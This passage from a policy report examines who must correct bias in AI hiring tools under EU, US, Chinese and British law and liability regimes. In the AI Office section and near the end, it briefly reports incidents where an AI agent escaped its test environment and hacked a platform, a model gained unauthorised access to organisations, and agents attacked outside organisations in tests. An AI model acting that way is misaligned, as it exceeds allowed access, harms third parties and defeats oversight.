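| £20m | £6m | £4m | £4.4m |
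| £40m | £14m | £18m | £20.8m |

Once the developer has acted, the employers' checks prevent a further 42% of the original harm (82% minus 40%) for £10 million. They are worth adding if the harm exceeds £10m ÷ 0.42, or about £23.8 million. The best allocation therefore depends on both how serious the harm is and what each party can do.

The answer also depends on how many employers use the model. The developer's correction costs £2 million regardless of that number, while each employer pays for its own checks. Suppose the original figures describe 1,000 employers, each spending £10,000 on checks to address £20,000 of harm. If only 100 employers use the model, the total harm is £2 million. The developer's correction would prevent only £0.8 million of that harm for £2 million, while the employers' checks would prevent £1.4 million for £1 million. This makes the argument that flaws repeat somewhat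 more precise, because it shows that the case for a single correction by the developer gets stronger the more often a flaw recurs.

The 82% figure assumes that the two measures work independently. If the checks would have caught everything the developer's correction prevents, doing both prevents only 70%. With £40 million of harm, the gain from doing both is then £16 million, less than the £18 million from the checks alone.

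In practice nobody knows these percentages. A developer can't easily estimate how much harm a correction will prevent in products it has never seen, and the corrections described earlier often had smaller effects in use than in tests. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed a similar worry in 1972, arguing that a court need not do the calculation itself if it can identify the party best placed to do it and to act on the answer. That party is surely the developer for the choice of training data, and probably the employer or the vendor for one employer's shortlist.

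A deeper objection is that the least-cost principle ignores who bears the remaining harm. Of the £20 million at stake, the cheapest solution leaves £12 million of harm in place, and adding the employers' checks would reduce that to £3.6 million. The principle rules out the checks because they cost £10 million and prevent only £8.4 million of harm. But the companies would pay for the checks, while the applicants suffer the harm if they aren't done. Anyone who thinks that expense doesn't excuse discrimination will want the checks anyway. The least-cost principle is more persuasive as a guide to who should do the work than as a limit on how much anyone should have to do.

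Companies can often shift the cost of fixing a harm between themselves, whichever party the law makes responsible. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that an expert taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI in English law. A contract may move the cost to a company that can't fix the harm.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A developer may do less if it knows that the law will make someone else do more. The least-cost calculation misses this because it treats each party's effort as fixed. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this effect in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* using a game, a mathematical model of how parties act when each anticipates the others' choices.

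The game has a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose model, and one or more specialists that adapt it for particular uses. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialists or both. The creator then builds the model, choosing its safety and performance, and each specialist improves on it. The companies bargain in advance over how to share the revenue. The researchers assume that safety and performance are each a single number, that both cost money to improve, and that penalties are strict enough to make everyone obey.

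Their main result is that a weak minimum safety standard for specialists alone can leave the finished product less safe than no rule. A small example shows how, using a simplified game in which the revenue split is fixed at half each and the developer has only two options.

A developer can build a model with a safety score of 2 for £0.5 million or a score of 6 for £2 million. The vendor can raise the score for £1 million a point. Customers prefer safer products, so the finished product earns £4 million at a score of 2, £9 million at 5, £10 million at 6 and £11 million at 7.

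Without a rule, the vendor adds nothing to the score, because raising it from 2 to 5, for instance, would cost £3 million and increase its share of the revenue by only £2.5 million. The developer therefore earns £1.5 million from the poor model (half of £4 million, minus £0.5 million) and £3 million from the good one, so it builds the good one.

Now the regulator requires the vendor's product to score at least 5. If the developer builds the poor model, the vendor has to raise the score to 5. The product then earns £9 million, and the developer's profit is £4.5 million − £0.5 million = £4 million. That is more than the developer would make from the good model, so it builds the poor one, and the final score falls from 6 to 5.

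| Rule | Developer's profit with the poor model | Developer's profit with the good model | Final score | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1.5m | £3m | 6 | £5m |
| Vendor must reach 5 | £4m | £3m | 5 | £1.5m |
| Vendor must reach 7 | £5m | £3.5m | 7 | £0.5m |
| Developer must reach 6 and vendor 7 | Not allowed | £3.5m | 7 | £4.5m |

Before the rule, a careless developer lost sales. The rule guarantees that the vendor will repair a poor model well enough to sell, so carelessness becomes profitable for the developer. A stricter rule on the vendor does raise the score, but the vendor spends £5 million on improvements, most of which the developer could have made far more cheaply. Regulating both the developer and the vendor produces the same score and raises their combined profit from £5.5 million to £8 million.

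Laufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a numerical example with one creator and three specialists. Regulating only the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Regulating the creator as well avoided this and improved the least safe specialist's product. Their result supports the human rights committee's proposal to place duties along the whole chain. It also suggests that a modest testing rule could reduce safety if it applied only to vendors or employers.

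For bias, however, much depends on the assumption that customers pay more for a safer product. In the hiring case, the customer is the employer, but the bias harms the applicants. If employers don't notice or care about the bias, the product earns the same whatever its score. The developer would then build the poor model even without a rule, and requiring the vendor to reach 5 would raise the final score from 2 to 5. A weak rule can backfire only where the market already produces something better than the rule requires.

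## Whom does the law require to act?

Most of the laws that apply to the hiring case place duties on the vendor or the employer. The developer of the language model mainly has to document it, even though only the developer can change its original training. Some of the laws require a correction, while others require only a notice to the applicant.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Under the Act, the employer is a "deployer". The vendor is the "provider" of an AI system, because it sells the screening product under its own name. The language model's developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

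The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for analysing CVs (Euronews, 2025). The EU has delayed these duties, and for hiring tools they now begin on 2 December 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

The provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If it builds a system without training a model, this duty covers only its testing data. A vendor that writes prompts for another company's model is a hard case, because the model was trained on data that the vendor didn't choose and may never see. If the duty extends to that data, the vendor can't fulfil it alone.

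The duty to correct is easier to meet. A provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and tell the employers that use it. If the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. The vendor can comply without changing the model's weights, because it can rewrite its prompt, switch to another model or stop selling the product. But the Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so a ratio of 0.70 triggers the duty only if it points to a breach of a specific requirement, for example because the vendor never tested for bias.

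The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that the product poses a risk of the kind just described, it must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. An employer has the access it needs to do all of this. But the monitoring duty is weak because the employer carries it out "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions don't mention selection rates, the employer can argue that the Act never required it to calculate them.

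### Reporting serious incidents

Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could qualify. An employer that discovers a serious incident must tell the vendor immediately, and the vendor must report it to the national authority. The vendor must do so as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its product and the incident. In most cases, it must report no later than 15 days after it or the employer became aware of the incident.

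This standard suits a supply chain because the link only has to be to the product as a whole, so the vendor doesn't first have to work out whether the model or the prompt was at fault. But it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the product in a way that might obscure the cause. A vendor that replaced the model on the day of the complaint without telling the authorities could destroy the evidence and break this rule.

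The EU has not delayed the reporting rules, but they cover only high-risk systems, and it has delayed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A hiring vendor therefore probably has nothing to report under them before December 2027. National laws against sex discrimination already apply to employers throughout the EU.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The delay comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties for hiring tools were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the required authorities. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028.

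Many hiring tools will escape for longer. The high-risk duties reach a product that was already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The vendor could launch its product in November 2027 and go on selling the same design to new employers. (If public authorities are meant to use the product, the vendor and those authorities have until August 2030 to comply.)

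This exemption could discourage repairs. Replacing the language model raised the impact ratio more than any other single change in the hiring case, but it might count as a significant change in design and bring the whole product under the Act. Editing a line of the prompt probably would not, so a vendor that wanted to stay exempt would have a reason to choose the weaker fix. It is also unclear what happens if the model's developer updates the model without the vendor's involvement.

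Another change in the omnibus may help with repairs, and it already applies. To find out whether a product disadvantages an ethnic group or disabled people, someone has to know which applicants belong to those groups. EU data protection law treats ethnicity and health as special categories of data and generally forbids processing them. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. European Union legislators have now extended it to deployers, and to the providers of other AI systems and models. (A person's sex isn't a special category, so the employer could always count the men and women on its shortlist.)

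To use this exception, a company must show that invented or anonymised data would not do the job. It must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it may not pass the data to anyone else. An employer could therefore use the exception to discover that a vendor's product disadvantages disabled applicants, but it could not send the vendor a list of those applicants. It would have to send totals, or invented CVs that reproduce the problem. The exception permits companies other than providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but does not require them to.

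### What developers must tell vendors

The rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must tell companies that build on its model what tasks the model is meant for, how to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data.

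The developer must also keep a fuller technical file for regulators, which must include its methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable. The information for vendors doesn't have to include these methods, so a regulator could learn how the developer looked for bias in its training data while the vendor, which needs that information to make a repair, could not.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide either set of documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. As a result, vendors may have less information about open models than about closed ones, even though open models are the ones whose weights they can change.

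From December 2027, a stronger duty will require the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The omnibus made clear that this duty covers suppliers of AI models, including open-source general-purpose models, and added fines for breaching it.

This is the Act's most direct way of helping a vendor that can't fulfil its duty alone. If the vendor can't test for bias because it doesn't know when the model changes, the developer would have to agree to tell it about changes. The developer has to supply information and access, but it doesn't have to improve the model. It will probably also write the agreement, since it has thousands of customers and the vendor has only one or two possible suppliers. A developer that lets anyone download its weights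 probably couldn't sign an agreement with every company that does so.

### When the employer becomes the provider

A company can take on a provider's duties by changing someone else's system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the wording of the rule, under which a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
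- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

In the hiring case, an employer that only adjusts the cut-off in the product's settings would probably remain a deployer, because the vendor planned for that change. An employer that instead had its staff paste CVs into a general chatbot for scoring could fall into the third situation. It would then have to test the system for bias, document it and correct it, with access only to the text it types in.

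Under the amended rule, the original provider must help a company in this position by handing over technical documentation, describing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and giving access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. That seems fair to the chatbot company, which never offered a hiring tool, but it leaves the employer with a provider's duties and nobody obliged to help.

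What counts as a "substantial modification" is still uncertain. The term covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect whether the system complies, or that alter its purpose. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises AI models, was still developing guidelines on this question and on responsibilities along the supply chain. CERRE wants practical criteria with examples, so that new obligations follow real changes in risk and not minor technical adjustments.

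### When a fine-tuned model counts as a new one

Article 25 covers AI systems, but the Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that this happens only if the company's changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

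Developers measure computation in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Suppose the language model in the hiring case took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The line is then

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵

A vendor whose fine-tuning used 10²¹ operations would be at one ten-thousandth of the line. Even that would be a big project for a company of its kind. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. If the model has 300 billion weights and a CV is about 1,000 tokens long, each CV takes

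6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 1,000 = 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations

At that rate, 10²¹ operations would cover about 560,000 CVs, far more than the few thousand pairs the vendor might use to correct a bias. The vendor would need about 5.6 billion CVs to reach the threshold.

A vendor often can't find out how much computation the developer used to train the model. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the amount of training computation above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in that class. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³.

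| | Operations | The vendor's fine-tuning as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Line if the vendor knows the original figure | 10²⁵ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Line if it doesn't, for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 3,300 |
| Line if it doesn't, for another general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | 1 in 33 |

For the model in this example, the substitute threshold is a third of the real one. The developer's secrecy can therefore bring a company that modifies its model under the rules sooner, but this vendor is still far below even the substitute threshold.

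The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present. It set the threshold high partly to avoid burdening companies that make small changes. Companies that meet it have to document only their own changes and the data they added, unless the original model posed a systemic risk, in which case they also take on the duties for such models. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

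Computation is a sensible rough measure of how much more a modified model can do, but a poor measure of bias. A vendor could fine-tune the model on 5,000 of an employer's past decisions and undo the developer's correction, using less than a millionth of the computation that would make the vendor a model provider under the rules. The developer's documents would then no longer describe the model's behavior accurately, and the model rules would not require anyone to update them.

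The vendor is still the provider of the screening product, so the high-risk duties will apply to that product however little computation the vendor used. The gap is more serious for a company that fine-tunes a model and passes it on to others without building any high-risk system. The guidelines add that, when a model is fine-tuned through an API, control of the weights may matter. If the host keeps the weights, the host might count as the company that modified the model.

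### The Commission's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall would not reach open weights that others had already downloaded.

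Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews reporting on the best-known requests, in which the AI Office questioned the two companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bias does not appear to have been the reason for these requests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

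These powers match the developer's access well, but it is difficult to find a duty that the developer has broken. Developers must document their models unless the open-source exemption applies. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so a bias that spread through thousands of hiring products could in principle qualify. But the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance does not include discrimination among the four risks they must always assess. Those are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

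The law also divides supervision between regulators. If the language model's developer had built the screening product itself, the AI Office would supervise both. Because a separate vendor built the product, a national authority supervises the vendor and the employer, while the AI Office supervises the developer. The national authority can make the vendor withdraw its product, but it can't order the developer to retrain the model and would have to ask the Commission to use its powers. So a regulator, like a company, may find the bias but be unable to correct its source.

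### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on algorithmic discrimination. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, assess their systems' impact every year, and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it in May.

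The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the old law's duty of care and impact assessments, and mostly requires companies to inform one another and the people affected. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers this the biggest structural difference between the two laws.

The vendor in the hiring case is a "developer" under this law. It must tell the employer the product's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it (as far as the vendor knows), its known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its results. It must also announce any update that it knows or should know is likely to change the product's results materially. A vendor that uses a model through an API can announce updates to that model only if the host tells it about them or the vendor's own tests detect them.

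The company that trained the language model will often fall outside the law. A component maker counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of a system for making important decisions about people. Even then, it is exempt if it did not actually know that someone had built the component into such a system. This gives developers of general models a reason not to ask customers what they are building, whereas some researchers recommend that developers check on their customers.

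The employer must tell applicants that it uses the product. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain what part the product played and how to request more information, including the product's name, version and developer. The applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overrule the product, must look at the original evidence, and must not simply default to the product's output.

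These rights would give the rejected applicant much more than she has in most places. She would learn that software was involved and who made it. The employer has the access it needs to do everything the law requires of it. But it could send all 1,490 notices and reconsider every application on request without ever calculating the impact ratio.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a company can fix a violation, it usually gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, so an employer that sent no notices could owe up to $29.8 million if each missing notice counted as a violation. This law would not penalize an employer for a ratio of 0.70 if it had sent every notice.

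Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies to that ratio. The new law states that both developers and deployers may be liable under the discrimination law, in proportion to their fault, but a developer is liable only if the deployer used its product as intended. The new law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. These provisions give both the vendor and the employer a reason to correct the part of the product that each controls.

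### US federal purchasing

The federal government has no general law requiring companies to correct biased AI, but it sets conditions for the models it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model should be truthful and accurate, and it should be ideologically neutral. In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts.

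"Bias" has a different meaning in this order, which is about answers that favour an ideology and names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example. It describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The order doesn't address gaps between the scores of men's and women's CVs, although a model that marked equally qualified women down might well fail the principle of accuracy.

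Under the contract, the supplier gets a reasonable time to correct a breach. If it fails, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of taking the model out of use. These penalties fall on whoever signed the contract, which may be a reseller that can't retrain the model. The order partly allows for this, because suppliers can meet the demand for openness about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable.

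In the hiring case, these rules would apply only if the employer were a federal agency. They could still influence the model everyone else uses, because a developer is unlikely to train separate models for government and private customers. A developer that stopped its model from marking down career breaks would have little to fear from the order, but one that raised all women's scores might worry about losing federal contracts.

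### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, come closest to explicitly requiring a fix to the model itself. Providers must take effective steps to prevent discrimination, including by sex, ethnicity, age, occupation and health, when they design algorithms, choose training data, train models and offer services. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report it to the authorities.

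An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce the same content again. The final version drops the deadline and gives further training as one example of a suitable measure. This approach is wiser because such corrections have often had side effects or failed to last.

Whether a provider can comply depends on its place in the supply chain. The measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer services, including through an API. They therefore cover both a developer that sells API access and a company that builds a public chatbot on it. The developer can retrain its model, while the chatbot company can filter the output but has to ask the developer for anything more.

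These rules fit the hiring product poorly. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, and a tool that a vendor sells to employers may not be one. The duty to retrain also concerns illegal content, meaning something the model wrote. A score of 58 instead of 66 is not obviously content, and it can be recognized as illegal only by comparing it with other applicants' scores.

### Great Britain

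In Britain, the main duty is on the employer. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate in how they decide whom to hire. This includes indirect discrimination, which means using a practice that applies to everyone but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Using the screening product is such a practice. The employer would struggle to justify using it, since nothing about the job explains the gap, and the fact that another company wrote the software makes no difference.

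The Act applies to the vendor only in special situations, such as when the vendor knowingly helps the employer discriminate. A vendor that had seen the 0.70 figure and kept supplying the product unchanged might be liable, but one that never checked would lack the required knowledge. This is one reason the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants duties further up the supply chain.

A party with a legal duty may lack the information it needs to fulfil it, as South Wales Police did when it used facial recognition software to look for wanted people in crowds. Public bodies have an additional duty under the Equality Act to consider how their actions affect equality. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons.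 The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force from its own duty. A public body that can't get the information it needs may therefore have to test the software itself or not use it.

That approach gives buyers a good reason to demand information before they sign a contract, but it doesn't fix the developer's model. If a rejected applicant wins her case, the employment tribunal can award compensation and recommend steps to reduce the effect on her. Until 2015 it could also recommend changes to benefit the wider workforce, but Parliament removed that power. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public regulator, can investigate an employer and require a plan to prevent further discrimination. Neither the tribunal nor the Commission can order the developer to correct its model.

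### The duties in the hiring case

The table shows what each party would have to do about the 0.70 impact ratio and whether it has the access to do it.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 | Vendor | Test for bias; correct or withdraw the product | Can change the prompt or the model it uses, but needs the developer's help to examine the training data |
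| EU high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 | Employer | Monitor, suspend use and report | Sufficient |
| EU model rules, in force | Model developer | Document the model; reduce any systemic risk | Sufficient, but no clear duty to correct this bias |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Vendor | Describe the product and announce updates | Depends on what the developer discloses |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Employer | Notify applicants and offer human review | Sufficient, but the duty doesn't include calculating the ratio |
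| US federal purchasing rules | Supplier, if the employer is a federal agency | Meet the principles of accuracy and neutrality | A reseller can change only the prompt and software |
| China's 2023 measures | Provider, if the service is open to the public | Prevent discrimination; correct illegal content, for example by further training | Sufficient for the developer, but not for a vendor that uses its API |
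| Britain's Equality Act, in force | Employer | Not use a practice with an unjustified disadvantage | Can stop using the product but not repair it |

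## Who pays when a harm was not fixed, and does that lead to repairs?

In the hiring case, the women the employer has already turned down would have to claim compensation. Which company ends up paying depends on the kind of claim they bring and on the contracts between the companies, and that company may not be able to repair the model.

### Grounds for a claim

To win a negligence claim, the applicant must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. She would need the developer's or the vendor's internal records to show this. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss, such as a missed job. How much care a developer must take is also unsettled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points to a case that may help settle it. California sued OpenAI on 16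 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay if the claimant shows that its product was defective and that the defect caused damage, even if the manufacturer was careful. But the law covers only certain kinds of damage.

Discrimination law usually puts the cost on the employer. In the European Union, it also makes discrimination easier to prove. In the 1989 Danfoss case, the EU's Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning seems to apply to a CV score that nobody can explain, but a rejected applicant rarely has the figures to compare groups. In 2012 the court held that a rejected applicant, Galina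 Meister, had no right under EU law to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though the employer's refusal to tell her anything could count against it.

Contracts come in afterwards. They determine how the companies share the bill, and the applicant has no say in them.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

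The directive counts software as a product, and its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A language model inside someone else's product is a component. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product if the component caused the product's defect. Suppose a vendor sells an app that advises people on their medicines, and the language model inside it recommends a dangerous dose. An injured patient can claim the full amount from either the vendor or the developer, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other.

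EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* includes a recital that exempts free and open-source software from product liability if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds a model covered by this exemption into a commercial app is liable for the model's defects and can't pass the claim on to its developers.

Manufacturers have long been able to avoid liability by showing that a defect did not exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts and doesn't fix it can therefore be liable for later injuries, which gives it a reason to fix the flaw. The position is less clear for open weights. The directive's definition of control includes the ability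 to supply an update, and a developer can publish corrected weights but can't install them on other people's computers.

The directive also helps claimants who don't know how a product works. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company then has to disprove it.

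The patient can therefore sue the vendor without working out whether the prompt or the model caused the bad advice. The vendor will still have to work that out to recover money from the developer, which has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the vendor's app.

None of this helps in the hiring case. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A recital states that discrimination, like an invasion of privacy or a purely economic loss, does not by itself trigger liability. Personal injury does include medically recognised harm to mental health, but a woman who became clinically depressed after the rejection would still have to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and an unfair score fits that test poorly.

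In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have filled part of this gap. It would have applied to claims based on fault, and the Commission gave discrimination in AI recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, which member states and the European Parliament had not agreed on.

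Some members of the Parliament, including Brando Benifei, now want a replacement. Benifei discusses the gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, where Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, names Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss as others who have raised the issue. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The renewed calls follow incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests, so a new proposal might do little about biased hiring.

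### A hiring vendor in court

The leading American case on AI hiring concerns whether a vendor can be liable to applicants it never dealt with. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him at the many employers that use them.

In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed job applicant Derek Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software, because those employers had allegedly handed Workday part of the work of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for people aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step is low. Other applicants had until 7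 March 2026 to join.

Workday also argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held, HR Dive reports. The age claims survived. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order of 6 March did little and that the case continues.

In the latest ruling, in June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed because the law could apply to what happened at Workday's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Workday had argued that the law did not cover its screening of out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

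If the agency argument succeeds at trial, vendors will have to pay for bias in products that they can change and their customers can't. Even then, the cause of the bias will be hard to establish. The plaintiffs blame both flawed training data and the employers' own biases, and Workday could blame its customers' settings, since some employers can turn its AI features on or off, according to Midpage, a legal research service. The agency argument would also be difficult to extend to the developer of a general language model, because employers don't delegate any part of the hiring decision to the developer.

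In disparate impact cases under Title VII, American courts can award lost pay but not general damages. They can also order a defendant to stop or change a practice, which comes closer to ordering a repair than negligence law does. But such an order binds only the companies that are parties to the case. If the developer isn't one of them, the vendor would have to comply by changing its prompt, settings or supplier.

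### When the developer is the defendant

A lawsuit against Character.AI came closer to the situation of a developer whose model is used in another company's product. Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her teenage son, who had used its chatbot. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the court's 2025 ruling that the app could count as a product and that her claim over defects in its design could proceed. The court also let her pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, the underlying model technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not establish when a developer is liable for a product that another company built on its model.

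A developer is easier to hold liable when it also runs the product. A regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries wrongly linked two publishers to subscription traps and fraud. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) dates the decision to 28 May, though news of it came out in June 2026.

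Google argued that it had not adopted other people's content as its own, and that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. In *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Connor (2026) reports that the judges rejected both arguments because the summaries were new statements in Google's own words. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling is not final.

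PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that each further violation could cost Google up to €250,000. It also explains that German courts had previously held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement. Under that rule, a company can wait for complaints, whereas liability from the start gives it a reason to look for errors first.

The ruling puts the cost on Google, which trains the model, runs it and publishes the result. But Google could probably comply by blocking a few sentences about two publishers, without changing the model. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that it would be good if liability forced Google to invest until such errors became very rare. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, but the true figure must be lower, because he assumes that every search produces a summary. Still, with so many errors,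 Google might find a general repair cheaper than thousands of separate court orders.

### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that making AI's creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. However, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish whether the developer or the deployer should pay. In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force told companies to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

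That month Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make developers liable for harm their AI agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A rival bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would base liability on fault, holding developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

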